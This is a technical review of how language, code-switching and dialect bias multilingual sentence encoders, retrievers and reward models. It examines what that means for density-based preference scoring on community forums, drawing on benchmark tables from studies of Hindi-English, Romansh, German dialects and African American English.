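Models that embed pictures and captions separately, as text encoders do with queries and documents, favoured English less than the models that generate text. But the SigLIP 2 models tended to penalise Hindi and Japanese captions, and one version of NLLB-SigLIP was biased against European languages.

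When Manea and colleagues replaced the incorrect captions with random ones, the task became so easy that few errors remained. Language preference therefore mattered mainly when the options were similar, as candidate replies to the same post often are.

### What remains of English preference after calibration

Park and colleagues argue that most of the English preference in earlier studies arises because the answers are mostly in English documents. They used questions from the same source as Wang and colleagues and counted how often the page with the answer existed in each language's Wikipedia. The share was 73% for English and at most 1.4% for each of the six other languages they list, including German and Japanese. The dataset's creators had labelled its answers in English Wikipedia, so a retriever with no language preference would still return many English documents.

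To correct for this, Park and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the raw MLRS score for each pair of query and document languages. Its inputs include where the correct pages are, how large each language's Wikipedia is, how long its passages are, how many questions concern that language's region and how much of the top 50 is in that language. The part of the score that the regression cannot explain, plus the overall average, is the calibrated preference. The table shows how far English documents lead documents in the query's own language, averaged over three encoders:

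| Query language | English lead, raw | English lead, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | +7.5 | −5.5 |
| Spanish | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Italian | +5.6 | +1.6 |
| French | +4.1 | +1.1 |
| Korean | +2.2 | −5.7 |
| Japanese | −0.1 | −10.5 |
| Chinese | −0.5 | −11.9 |

On average, English starts 3.5 points ahead of the query's language and ends 4.1 points behind. It remains ahead only for French, Italian and Spanish queries, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Park and colleagues conclude that retrievers fundamentally favor documents in the query's language, which agrees with the multilingual E5 results.

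However, the calibration probably removes too much, because one of its inputs, the share of each language in the top 50, comes from the retriever's own results. If a retriever favours English, English documents take up more of the top 50, and the regression then subtracts that effect as if it came from the collection.

Some of the calibrated scores also seem implausible. For Spanish queries, calibration raises the score for Chinese documents from 34.0 to 40.4 and lowers the score for Spanish documents from 41.3 to 38.2, yet these encoders are unlikely to prefer Chinese documents to Spanish ones. The raw scores therefore overstate the preference for English, and the calibrated scores may well understate it. All eight languages in the comparison are large, so neither set of scores covers the communities with the fewest alternatives.

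### How far to trust the benchmarks

The texts in these tests are mostly translations. Machines translated mMARCO from English, professional translators produced the questions that Park and Wang and their colleagues used, and Belebele's passages come from the translated FLORES collection. A Hausa version of such a test measures whether an encoder can find Hausa text about topics that English speakers wrote or asked about. Translations also tend to keep the structure of the source text, which could make them easier to match than posts originally written in Hausa.

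Some tests are also easier than they look because matching words is enough to find many of the answers. On the Large-Scale dataset, BM25, a word-matching method, ranked the correct article in the top ten 63.5% of the time, even though the query and the article are always in different languages. The figure was 76.3% for Spanish articles but 7.1% for Chinese ones. Names that look the same in both languages probably explain much of this, so multilingual E5's 93.8% on this dataset is weak evidence that it compares meanings across languages.

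Rankings also change with the dataset. In *MLAIRE*, llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 came second of the 33 retrievers on XQuAD but 20th on Belebele, where even the much older LaBSE beat it. The two datasets differ in their texts as well as their languages, so language may not explain the whole drop. Still, a developer who used results from XQuAD's 12 languages to pick an encoder for a small language could pick a poor one.

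Many developers choose encoders from public leaderboards such as MTEB's, which ranks them on a large collection of embedding tests. In *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models*, Gjorgjevikj (2026) examined MTEB's coverage of Slavic languages and varied the ranking method and the mix of datasets to see whether the encoders' order held. A small group did consistently well, notably llama-embed-nemotron-8b, multilingual-e5-large-instruct and the Qwen3 encoders. But Gjorgjevikj identifies the scarcity of datasets as a major obstacle to robust evaluation and proposes publishing a score for the strength of the evidence beside each ranking.

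Most low-resource languages have far fewer datasets than Russian, Polish or Czech. The multilingual extension of MTEB includes XQuAD, MLQA and Belebele, but of these only Belebele covers more than 12 languages. Belebele has 488 passages per language, so a small language's retrieval score may depend largely on those passages. They come from FLORES. *ALEE*, which tests encoders with altered English sentences, also uses FLORES, so good results on Belebele and *ALEE* are not independent evidence.

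A leaderboard score can hide same-language preference too. Multilingual-e5-large-instruct is in Gjorgjevikj's robust group, and the related model multilingual-e5-large has one of the strongest same-language preferences that *MLAIRE* measured. Standard tests also assign each text to a single language, so they leave out code-mixed posts.

### From search scores to acceptance density

Results from mixed-language pools matter little for a forum that uses one small language. Multilingual-e5-large did badly when the pool mixed Arabic and English documents, but found 88 to 95% of the answers when the question and document were in the same language. A search test within the community's language is more useful to a developer, preferably with texts written by native speakers.

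For a forum that mixes languages, a low TLR@k is a good reason to reject an encoder, since relevant minority-language threads would seldom be among the 150 neighbours of a majority-language question. A high TLR@k is less informative because TLR@k depends only on the order of the results, whereas acceptance density adds up distances.

An embedding can score perfectly on retrieval tests and still give equally suitable replies different acceptance densities. Suppose that, in the 90 to 10 forum from the discussion of offsets, the offset adds 0.4 to squared distances between languages. The squared distance between suitable texts is then 0.4 within a language and 0.8 across languages, while unrelated texts in the same language are at 1.0. A search returns every relevant text in both languages before any irrelevant one, so with a large enough k, Recall@k, nDCG@k and TLR@k are all perfect. But a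 reply in the majority language has an acceptance density of 0.583, and an equally suitable reply in the minority language has 0.392. DPO would train the model to prefer the majority language.

In this case, the version in the query's language would always come first, so the Language Preference Rate would be 100%. That shows a preference exists but not how large it is, because an offset of 0.01 would give the same rate. To predict the effect on density scores, a developer has to measure the distances between translations and compare them with the distances between different replies in one language.

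Search tests are also a poor guide to scoring replies, even when all the text is in one language. They measure whether an encoder places a question near a passage that answers it, while acceptance density compares one reply with another. If someone on a support forum asks whether to skip a meal, a reply that encourages it and a reply that gently argues against it are both relevant. A retriever should return both, but the community may accept only one.

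## Code-switched posts

Bilingual people often mix two languages in the same sentence. On an Indian forum about work, someone might write "Yaar mera manager chhutti approve nahi kar raha, kya karu?", which means "Mate, my manager isn't approving my leave, what should I do?" Word by word:

| yaar | mera | manager | chhutti | approve | nahi | kar | raha | kya | karu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
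| mate | my | manager | leave | approve | not | do | -ing | what | should I do |
| Hindi | Hindi | English | Hindi | English | Hindi | Hindi | Hindi | Hindi | Hindi |

The grammar is Hindi, and "approve" needs the Hindi *kar* ("do") to work as a verb. The writer has also romanised the Hindi, writing it in Latin letters instead of its usual script, Devanagari, where *nahi* is नहीं.

Many Hindi speakers use Latin letters by default on social media. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a study of mixed Hindi–English social media in which native Hindi speakers wrote 93% of their posts in Latin letters and 3% in Devanagari.

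Mixing is common in other languages too. In *MiLQ*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) showed bilingual speakers of eight languages three versions of each search query, one in their own language, one in English and one mixing the two. Three people judged each query and could choose more than one version. For short queries where most of them agreed, the mixed version averaged 1.43 votes, compared with 0.89 for English and 0.87 for their own language. Somali speakers, who said they used English for modern concepts, gave the mixed version an average of 2.26 votes, but Swahili speakers preferred plain English.

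### Vocabulary, spelling and script

A tokenizer usually keeps "manager" whole and splits *chhutti* into pieces. Some romanised Hindi words, such as *main* ("I") and *hum* ("we"), are also spelled like unrelated English words. The Hindi and English readings start from the same vector, so the encoder can separate them only by context.

Romanised spelling also varies. *Nahi* appears as *nahin*, *nhi* and *nai* too, and each spelling can produce different subwords. Bengali writers sometimes type *6ilo* for *chhilo* ("was"), because the Bengali word for six begins with the same sound. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* points out that models have no large, well-organised corpus of real spellings to learn from.

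The encoder's Hindi training text is mostly in Devanagari. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found little overlap between models' internal representations of native-script and romanised text. The separation persisted in Llama-3-8B, although it could translate romanised text into English. Its translations scored 0.67 for Russian and 0.42 for Hindi on similarity to a reference translation, so the evidence that it understood the romanised text is weaker for Hindi.

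### Finding a translation among eleven sentences

In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) measured how closely encoders match mixed Hindi-English sentences with their translations. They combined three public collections into 21,139 sentences, each in English, Devanagari Hindi and a romanised mixture of the two. Google Translate produced most of the Hindi, but the results barely changed when they used another translation system.

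For each test sentence, the encoder had to pick out the translation from eleven candidates of similar length: the correct one and ten distractors. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time. Mazumder and colleagues tested multilingual BERT and XLM-R, along with versions that other researchers had trained further on mixed Hindi–English text. Some of that text was entirely in Latin letters and some also included Devanagari. The table shows final-layer accuracy in per cent, averaged over the two search directions:

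| Encoder | Script of further training text | English–Hindi | English–mixed | Hindi–mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | none | 54.3 | 48.8 | 32.7 |
| Multilingual BERT | Latin | 32.9 | 62.3 | 26.8 |
| Multilingual BERT | Latin and Devanagari | 51.3 | 64.4 | 49.2 |
| XLM-R | none | 56.6 | 50.6 | 39.4 |
| XLM-R | Latin | 21.3 | 68.5 | 20.3 |
| XLM-R | Latin and Devanagari | 84.1 | 89.7 | 75.3 |

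Without further training, both encoders match English with Hindi best and Hindi with mixed text worst, even though Hindi and the mixed text share many words, written in different scripts. Further training on romanised text improves English–mixed matching but worsens English–Hindi matching. Mazumder and colleagues suggest that the training moves English closer to the mixed text, with which it shares a script and many words, and further from Devanagari Hindi.

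Mazumder and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but in the table it seems to depend on the script. When the training text included Devanagari, XLM-R improved on all three pairs, and multilingual BERT lost only three points on English–Hindi. The models may also differ in other ways, since Mazumder and colleagues did not train them. A developer who tunes an encoder on romanised posts alone could therefore harm community members who write in Devanagari.

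The test is easy with only ten distractors. With 100, the untuned XLM-R's accuracy on Hindi–mixed pairs falls from 39% to 20%, though the three pairs still rank in the same order. A forum search would have to choose among thousands of posts. Multilingual BERT and XLM-R were also never trained as sentence encoders, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well a dedicated encoder would do.

The scoring used raw dot products, which favour long vectors. This bias might explain why multilingual BERT retrieved the Hindi translation of an English sentence 75% of the time but the English translation of a Hindi sentence only 34% of the time. Acceptance density computed with unit-length embeddings would not have this problem.

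Mazumder and colleagues also estimated how much each word in a mixed sentence contributes to the sentence's vector. In every model, the average English word contributed substantially more than the average Hindi word. The English translation also predicted the mixed sentence's vector better than the Hindi translation, but the two together predicted it best, so the Hindi adds information that the English lacks.

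### Training on all three versions

To bring the versions closer together, Mazumder and colleagues trained the encoders further on 80% of the corpus and tested them on the rest. For a sentence with English, Hindi and mixed vectors e, h and c, they added a penalty to the encoder's ordinary training loss L:

L + 0.05 × [ (1 − cos(e, h)) + (1 − cos(e, c)) + (1 − cos(h, c)) ] / 3

The penalty falls as the three vectors turn towards the same direction. To measure whether all three pairs benefit, they propose the Cross-Lingual Alignment Score (CLAS):

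CLAS = mean accuracy − direction gap − spread

The direction gap is the average difference in accuracy between the two search directions, and the spread is the standard deviation across the three language pairs. For multilingual BERT, the score is 45.28 − 21.89 − 9.19 = 14.20 before training and 63.64 − 4.15 − 8.52 = 50.97 after. About half of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, and most of the rest comes from a smaller direction gap.

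Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a dedicated encoder, improved from 22.1 to 79.6 at the last layer and from 50.3 to 67.7 averaged over all layers. The last layer matters more in practice because an encoder's embeddings usually come from it. Its starting score of 22.1 is surprisingly poor for a model built to compare texts.

Gains elsewhere were smaller. XLM-R rose from 39.5 to 47.5, but its English–Hindi accuracy fell from 56.6% to 54.0%. The XLM-R version already trained on both scripts hardly changed, from 73.1 to 73.5.

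The penalty pulls translations together but doesn't push unrelated sentences apart. When Mazumder and colleagues used a standard contrastive loss on the same sentences, multilingual BERT reached 86.8 and XLM-R 58.1. The benefit may therefore come more from having parallel sentences in all three forms than from this particular loss. Fazili and Jyothi (2022), in *Aligning Multilingual Embeddings for Improved Code-switched Natural Language Understanding*, had already used parallel text to align word vectors, and reported gains of up to 7.32% on Hindi–English sentiment analysis.

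Mazumder and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders to detect sentiment and hate speech in tweets. They trained separate classifiers on the mixed tweets, on English translations and on Hindi translations, and tested each classifier on all three. Their consistency score is the mean F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) minus its standard deviation across the three tests. These are the averages over the three training languages:

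| Encoder | Sentiment, before | Sentiment, after | Hate speech, before | Hate speech, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.401 | 0.490 | 0.522 | 0.595 |
| XLM-R | 0.572 | 0.599 | 0.631 | 0.670 |

The results on the original mixed tweets matter most for a forum. Adding mixed tweets to the classifiers' training raised multilingual BERT's F1 for sentiment from 0.52 to 0.63 and XLM-R's from 0.66 to 0.69. For hate speech, it raised XLM-R's F1 from 0.68 to 0.70 but lowered multilingual BERT's from 0.67 to 0.66. The improvement in hate speech detection therefore came largely from the translated versions.

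Those translations are also less natural than the tweets, because a language model wrote them. For sentiment, the model's prompt included the correct label and an instruction to preserve it, so the translations may express the sentiment more plainly than the tweets.

### Other language pairs

Dedicated encoders also lose accuracy on mixed text in other languages. For *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), three of the authors rewrote English search queries as natural mixtures with Chinese or Japanese. One query became "Should teachers get 终身教职?", with only "tenure" in Chinese. The documents stayed in English. These are the nDCG@10 scores for the Chinese mixtures, where 100 is a perfect ranking:

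| Encoder | Arguments, English query | Arguments, mixed query | Covid research, English query | Covid research, mixed query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | 42.5 | 22.9 | 66.6 | 50.4 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 49.3 | 42.8 | 71.6 | 56.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 71.7 | 61.3 | 89.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 75.8 | 68.6 | 94.7 | 89.7 |

Every encoder does worse on mixed queries, and the English-only e5-large-v2 loses the most on both collections. With about 50 queries per collection, small differences between encoders are unreliable.

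Missing vocabulary explains part of the loss. Zeng and colleagues added common Chinese words to e5-large-v2 and built each word's starting vector from its English translations. On average across four test collections, this recovered 8.2 of the 11.9 points the encoder had lost. The same treatment for Japanese recovered 5.1 of 12.5 points.

The loss may not come from mixing itself, because replacing English words with Chinese ones also moves the query away from the documents' language. In a separate test with Chinese documents, adding English to Chinese queries lowered scores by 4.6 to 7.9 points. When Kim and colleagues tested Swahili and Somali speakers' queries on English news, mixed queries did better than queries in the speakers' own language but worse than English ones. Word matching had a mean average precision of 12.4 out of 100 for own-language queries, 38.4 for mixed queries and 48.7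 for English ones.

Embeddings can show the same pattern. In *When Does Mixing Help?*, Zhu, Huang and Kan (2026) had a language model insert Chinese words into English queries. BGE-M3 placed the mixed queries close to the straight line between the English and Chinese versions, and queries with more Chinese lay closer to the Chinese end. The pattern also held for three other language pairs, including Hindi and Indonesian. However, Zhu and colleagues deliberately avoided the noise of romanised spelling, so the result may not apply to text like *chhutti approve nahi kar raha*.

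Hossain, Siraj and colleagues (2026) tested romanised text in *Constraint-Aware Conversational Job Recommendation in Code-Mixed Low-Resource Settings*. They turned Reddit discussions about careers in Bangladesh into 988 conversations, each in English and in a romanised Bengali–English mixture. A retriever then searched 22,410 job postings, 91% of them in English, for the one that matched each conversation. A version of multilingual E5 placed the correct job in its top ten for 51% of the English conversations but only 36% of the mixed ones.

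Word matching, by contrast, rose from 7% to 32%. Many of the words that match a posting in the mixed conversations are probably job terms, while everyday words in the English conversations match thousands of postings. The conversations are synthetic, and real posts may have less regular spelling.

E5 also scored the candidates very closely. The cosine similarities of the first- and tenth-ranked jobs differed by an average of 0.018 for English conversations and 0.014 for mixed ones. This is partly because E5's similarities usually fall in a narrow range. That does not change the ranking by itself, but with gaps this small, a minor change in spelling might.

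The closest benchmark to a real forum is a shared task that Chanda, Tewari and Pal describe in *Findings of the Code-Mixed Information Retrieval from Social Media Data*. Systems are given Facebook posts in Bengali and English and have to find the relevant comments among 107,900, some in Bengali script and some romanised. The best of eight teams combined three word-matching methods and had a mean average precision of only 0.21, where 1 is perfect. A system that added the encoder E5 and a reranker came second with 0.19.

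One team reranked its results with all-mpnet-base-v2, the default encoder in density-guided response optimization, and scored 0.05. The encoder may not be the cause of the low score, because the team's word-matching stage had already scored much lower than the winner's, and reranking raised the team's score by 83%. The benchmark's 30 test queries are also too few to settle which kind of system is better.

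### A forum in Hindi, English and a mixture

Suppose members of the work forum write in Devanagari Hindi, English and romanised mixtures of the two. One of them posts the question about leave, and a candidate reply is "HR ko email karo, proof rahega" ("Email HR, then you'll have proof").

The encoder first finds the 150 stored questions nearest to the new one. Mazumder and colleagues' measurements suggest that it would find relevant English threads more reliably than relevant Devanagari ones, and Hossain and colleagues measured how often a romanised question misses its English target. None of the benchmarks shows which threads a mixed question would retrieve from a pool of all three forms. If encoders favour a mixed question's own form, as many favour a query's language, the neighbourhood would presumably fill up with mixed threads, including some on other topics.

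The density score is harder to predict because it depends on where the encoder places mixed text. Say that 40% of the accepted replies in the neighbourhood are in English, 30% in Hindi and 30% mixed. Three candidates, one in each form, suit the question equally well. Suitable replies in the same form are a squared distance of 0.4 apart, and the median rule sets the bandwidth. With two hypothetical sets of distances between forms, the scores are:

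| Position of mixed text | English–Hindi distance | English–mixed | Hindi–mixed | English score | Hindi score | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two languages | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Off to one side | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The mixed reply scores highest in the upper row, which follows the pattern that Zhu and colleagues measured in BGE-M3, and lowest in the lower row, which follows the order that Mazumder and colleagues found in encoders without further training. DPO would teach the language model to mix languages in the upper case and to write English in the lower one, though the candidates are equally good. No study has yet measured acceptance density on a forum like this, so the direction of the error is unknown until someone measures the distances for the encoder being used.

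Comparing only mixed candidates would remove most of this effect, but the amount of English in a reply could still matter. For example, replacing "proof" with the Hindi *saboot* leaves the advice unchanged, but if romanised Hindi behaves like the Chinese in Zhu and colleagues' queries, it would move the reply away from the English posts and alter its score.

A change in a post's meaning could change its embedding too little. "HR ko email karo" means "email HR", and "HR ko email mat karo" means "don't email HR". The only difference is the Hindi word *mat*, and the English words probably contribute more to the vector. English encoders place many statements close to their opposites, and the same error seems likely here, but none of these studies tested romanised negation.

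## Dialects and unstandardised varieties

A dialect shares most of its words and grammar with a standard language, so an encoder trained on the standard can apply much of what it has learned to the dialect. But the remaining differences are irregular. Litschko, Kraus and colleagues (2024) note in *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval* that *München*, the German name for Munich, becomes *Münche* in Alemannic and *Minga* in Bavarian. Bavarian writers also use *Minkn*, *Münch'n* and five other spellings, because the dialect has no standard spelling.

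Dialect text is also seldom labelled as dialect. For *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) needed health questions in African American English, a variety that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They ran a classifier over an archive of 112,165 questions and found 656 such questions.

People also judge one another by dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which toxicity detectors were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. If a forum's moderators rely on such a detector, they will remove acceptable posts written in dialect before any encoder compares them. The accepted posts will then make the community's language look more standard than it is.

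### Six written forms of Romansh

Romansh, which about 60,000 people in Switzerland speak, has five traditional written varieties that differ considerably in spelling and pronunciation. It also has an official standard, Rumantsch Grischun, for government documents and communication between regions. *ALEE*, which tests whether an encoder matches a translation to the original English sentence or to an altered one, compares 14 encoders on all six:

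| Variety | Speakers | multilingual-E5-large-instruct | LaBSE | BGE-M3 | Average of 14 encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | official documents only | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.781 | 0.746 |
| Vallader | 6,500 | 0.804 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.729 |
| Sursilvan | 18,000 | 0.807 | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.724 |
| Puter | 5,500 | 0.795 | 0.778 | 0.753 | 0.717 |
| Surmiran | 3,000 | 0.778 | 0.788 | 0.738 | 0.712 |
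| Sutsilvan | 1,000 | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.700 |

Scores on Romansh are typically 10 to 20% below an encoder's average across languages. LaBSE, for example, scores 0.917 on all 61 languages but 0.794 on the six Romansh varieties. Guessing scores 0.5, so LaBSE loses about 30% of its advantage over guessing.

All 14 encoders do best on the official Romansh standard. Among the other five varieties, scores fall roughly with the number of speakers, but Vallader does about as well as Sursilvan, which has almost three times as many speakers. Subword fragmentation explains only part of these differences, since Puter splits into as few subwords as the standard does and still scores lower with every encoder.

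LaBSE ranks first among the encoders on the whole collection, but on Romansh multilingual-E5-large-instruct is slightly ahead of it, and gte-multilingual-base rises to fifth place.

An encoder's score for "Romansh" could easily be for the official standard, and would then overstate how well the encoder handles a forum whose members write Sutsilvan. The encoder would probably also do worse on everyday posts than its score suggests, because the test uses careful translations. If members write in several varieties, a developer also needs the distances between those varieties, which *ALEE* does not measure because it compares each one with English.

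Arabic has a similar mismatch on a much larger scale. In *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) point out that benchmarks concentrate on Modern Standard Arabic, although people use dialects in everyday communication. The performance of the 19 language models they tested varied substantially across dialects.

Averaging over dialects can hide differences between them. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) reports that losses were most concentrated in two regional groups, while some models did better on another group than on standard Vietnamese. A model can also have a small average loss and still perform poorly. Vistral-7B lost only 1.5% on average but scored about 50% on everything.

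### Searching dialect Wikipedias in standard German

Litschko and colleagues tested whether a query in the standard language can find documents in dialect. Their dataset, WikiDIR, uses the Wikipedias of seven regional languages and dialects of Germany. Each query is the standard German title of an article, and each document is the beginning of a dialect article. A document counts as relevant if it contains the dialect title as an exact phrase. Many articles also give the standard German name in their first sentence, so the researchers removed it to keep retrievers from matching it.

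They compared BM25 word matching with two neural retrievers built on multilingual BERT. MonoBERT is a reranker that reorders BM25's top 100 documents. ColBERT keeps a separate vector for every subword and matches the query's vectors with the document's. Litschko and colleagues trained versions of both on standard German alone and on the dialects. These are the nDCG@10 scores:

| Variety of the documents | BM25 | MonoBERT, trained on German | ColBERT, trained on German | ColBERT, trained on dialect |
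|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low German | 0.905 | 0.703 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Bavarian | 0.818 | 0.660 | 0.842 | 0.859 |
| Alemannic | 0.750 | 0.581 | 0.790 | 0.770 |
| Saterfrisian | 0.690 | 0.629 | 0.735 | 0.753 |
| Ripuarian | 0.669 | 0.575 | 0.628 | 0.670 |
| Rhine Franconian | 0.669 | 0.623 | 0.780 | 0.810 |
| North Frisian | 0.655 | 0.552 | 0.682 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.737 | 0.618 | 0.764 | 0.785 |

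When trained only on German, ColBERT beats BM25 on average and in five of the seven varieties Litschko and colleagues tested, while MonoBERT does worse than BM25. Their conclusion that neural retrievers trained this way do worse than BM25 therefore holds for MonoBERT but not for ColBERT. Training on dialect then adds only two points. This suggests that retrievers can apply what they learn from the standard language to dialects fairly well, though it depends on their design.

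The high BM25 scores probably reflect titles that are the same in dialect and standard German. Litschko and colleagues therefore made a harder set of queries from titles with known spelling variants, which native German speakers had collected at an average of 2.5 per title. BM25 scored 0.390 and ColBERT 0.428 when only documents with the article's own spelling counted as relevant. The scores fell to 0.353 and 0.411 when documents with the other spellings counted too, so both retrievers miss documents because of spelling, but ColBERT misses fewer.

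Retrieval scores also differ widely within a single dialect Wikipedia. BM25 scored 0.831 on Swabian articles and 0.538 on Central Alemannic ones, although both belong to the Alemannic edition.

Translating the documents into standard German with Llama 3 raised scores by 0.15 to 0.29. The gain may be smaller on forum posts, because Llama 3 was trained on Wikipedia, including the sentences that pair dialect names with standard ones. Adding dialect spellings to the query is simpler, and *Resource-Lean Lexicon Induction for German Dialects* (2026) reports that it improved BM25 retrieval in all five dialects tested.

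WikiDIR is only indirect evidence about acceptance density. Its relevance labels depend on exact phrases, so it mostly tests whether a retriever can match names. The encoders in density-guided response optimization reduce a whole text to one vector, which neither neural retriever does.

### How far dialect moves an embedding

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) measured how dialect affects the embeddings of EmbeddingGemma, a small sentence encoder from Google. Tweets in African American English had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with human rewrites in mainstream American English. Passages that a rule-based program had converted into five English dialects stayed above 0.98 with the originals. Unrelated texts averaged 0.41, and translations of the tweets' mainstream versions into six other languages averaged between 0.53 and 0.87. Dialect therefore changed a text's embedding less than translation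 did.

Yang takes the high similarities as evidence that the encoder treats the two versions as equivalent. But even a small shift can determine which reply in a pair is preferred. A cosine of 0.92 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.16. In the hypothetical forum with a 90 to 10 split, suitable replies in the same variety are a squared distance of 0.4 apart. If dialect adds 0.16 to that distance, a reply in the standard has an acceptance density of 0.596, and an equally suitable reply in dialect has 0.508. The standard reply's cosine with the accepted standard replies could drop from 0.80 to about 0.74, and its density would still be higher than the dialect reply's.

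A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to a shift of 0.04, which gives densities of 0.604 and 0.580. The true effect may lie between these cases, since people who rewrite a tweet also change words for reasons unrelated to dialect, while a program applies only a limited set of rules. Both calculations assume the same shift for every text, which is unlikely for a variety without fixed spelling.

Tang and colleagues tested whether such shifts affect search. They used five encoders and BM25 to search all 112,165 answers for the doctor's original answer to a patient's question. In one test, a program rewrote each of 4,999 mainstream questions three times with features of African American English. The other test compared the naturally written questions that the classifier had found with a similar number of mainstream ones.

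The score is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct answer. If one answer in ten slips from first to second place, the score falls by 0.05. Mainstream questions scored higher than questions in African American English by these amounts:

| Retriever | Rewritten questions | Natural questions |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 |
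| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 |

All the differences are statistically significant except BGE-large's on natural questions. Tang and colleagues say that the gap tends to be about 1.7 times larger for natural questions with all retrievers, but BGE-large's gap is smaller.

Each test has a weakness. Some rewritten questions are hardly believable, such as one that begins "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored", so garbled text may cause part of the gap. The natural questions come from different patients, and the questions in African American English contain more words such as "periods" and "baby", so the two groups ask about different things. The agreement between the tests is better evidence than either result alone.

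Tang and colleagues also found that adjusting for differences in vocabulary hardly reduced the gaps for rewritten questions. A simple classifier could identify the dialect from the embeddings with an F1 of about 99%. Translating the questions back into mainstream English helped only the weaker retrievers and did not close the gap.

On a forum, the same weakness would give a member who writes in dialect less relevant neighbours, which would affect the score of every candidate reply. Informal wording may cause a similar problem. In *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026), a study of farming advice in Bengali, a Google encoder found 97% of the answers to formal safety questions but 9% of the answers to farmers' colloquial questions. The two sets of questions also differ in subject, though BM25 was much more consistent across them.

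### Tokenizers, training and reward models

Researchers have studied dialect more in language models than in encoders. Yang gave models reasoning problems in mainstream and African American English, and accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower in African American English. Translating the problems or adding random typing errors lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Yet the models' internal vectors for the two dialect versions were closer together than the vectors for the original problems and their translated or misspelled versions. Similar vectors for two texts therefore do not guarantee that a model handles both equally well.

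Splitting text into subwords when a model is used does not explain the accuracy gap for African American English. Subword tokenizers do split the dialect into slightly more pieces, on average 0.07 more per word. But when Yang made nine language models read text one character at a time instead, the gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. The models had still learned from subwords, so the experiment cannot exclude an effect during training.

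An encoder trained on characters may handle dialect better than one trained on subwords, depending on the task. In *Modular Adaptation of Multilingual Encoders to Written Swiss German Dialect*, Vamvas, Aepli and Sennrich (2024) adapted several encoders to Swiss German and tested whether they could find a Swiss German sentence when given its Standard German version. A character-level encoder did best at this, but subwords worked better for labelling parts of speech.

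Yang also compared the training updates that different texts would cause in nine models. The updates for the two dialect versions of a problem had a cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in mainstream English. Deleting 15% of a text's characters gave a similar value, 0.36, so the measure evidently responds strongly to the form of the words. Yang did no training that could show what a model learns from dialect text.

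Developers train reward models on preference pairs to score replies, and these models could pass a dialect bias on to the language models they help to train. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. After a program converted the text into African American English, the models' accuracy at picking the better reply fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant in 12 models. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal higher, but for "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it scored a reply containing a PIN higher.

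All 17 models also scored the mainstream English version of a reply higher than the version converted by software into African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, however, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two had no significant preference. These texts differed from the models' training data because they had no prompts and were mostly tweets. But speakers had rated one of the conversion programs only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have scored the converted replies lower partly because the text was unnatural.

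Yang's results are similarly inconsistent. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores to the two dialect versions of a problem, even though the answer was the same. On average they favoured mainstream English for programming problems and African American English for logic and planning, but the effects were small.

Language models can show stronger dialect bias when they compare texts directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models, including DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Llama, rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Each pair expressed the same meaning in African American English and Standard American English. The models rated the African American English tweets less favourably, and most of the differences grew when they saw both tweets together.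 DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by an average of 52%. The increase was weaker in other versions of Llama. Training Llama 3.1 8B to give both tweets the same rating reduced the differences for only about half the traits.

This matters for the evaluation of density-guided response optimization because Gerard and Volkova used language models to judge pairs of replies. If the judges prefer mainstream English, they may mark down a model that has correctly learned a community's dialect. The size of this effect is unknown because Kondapally and colleagues tested judgements about traits, not relevance or authenticity.

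None of these studies can establish that sentence encoders have the same bias. An encoder built from a language model starts with what that model learned about dialects, but contrastive training can change the distances between embeddings considerably. The mechanism also differs, because a reward model can score mainstream English higher in every community, whereas acceptance density is higher for text that resembles the accepted posts. On a forum where most members write African American English, it would tend to be higher for that dialect.

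### When dialect marks a member

An encoder that ignored dialect would remove the penalty for minority writers, but it would also discard information that a community may care about. Litschko and colleagues give *Brötchen*, *Weckli* and *Semml* as regional words for bread rolls. On a Bavarian forum, *Semml* may mark the writer as a local. Suppose members welcome replies in dialect and ignore the same advice in standard German. Such an encoder would give both versions the same acceptance density, so the preference pairs would contain no information about which one members prefer.

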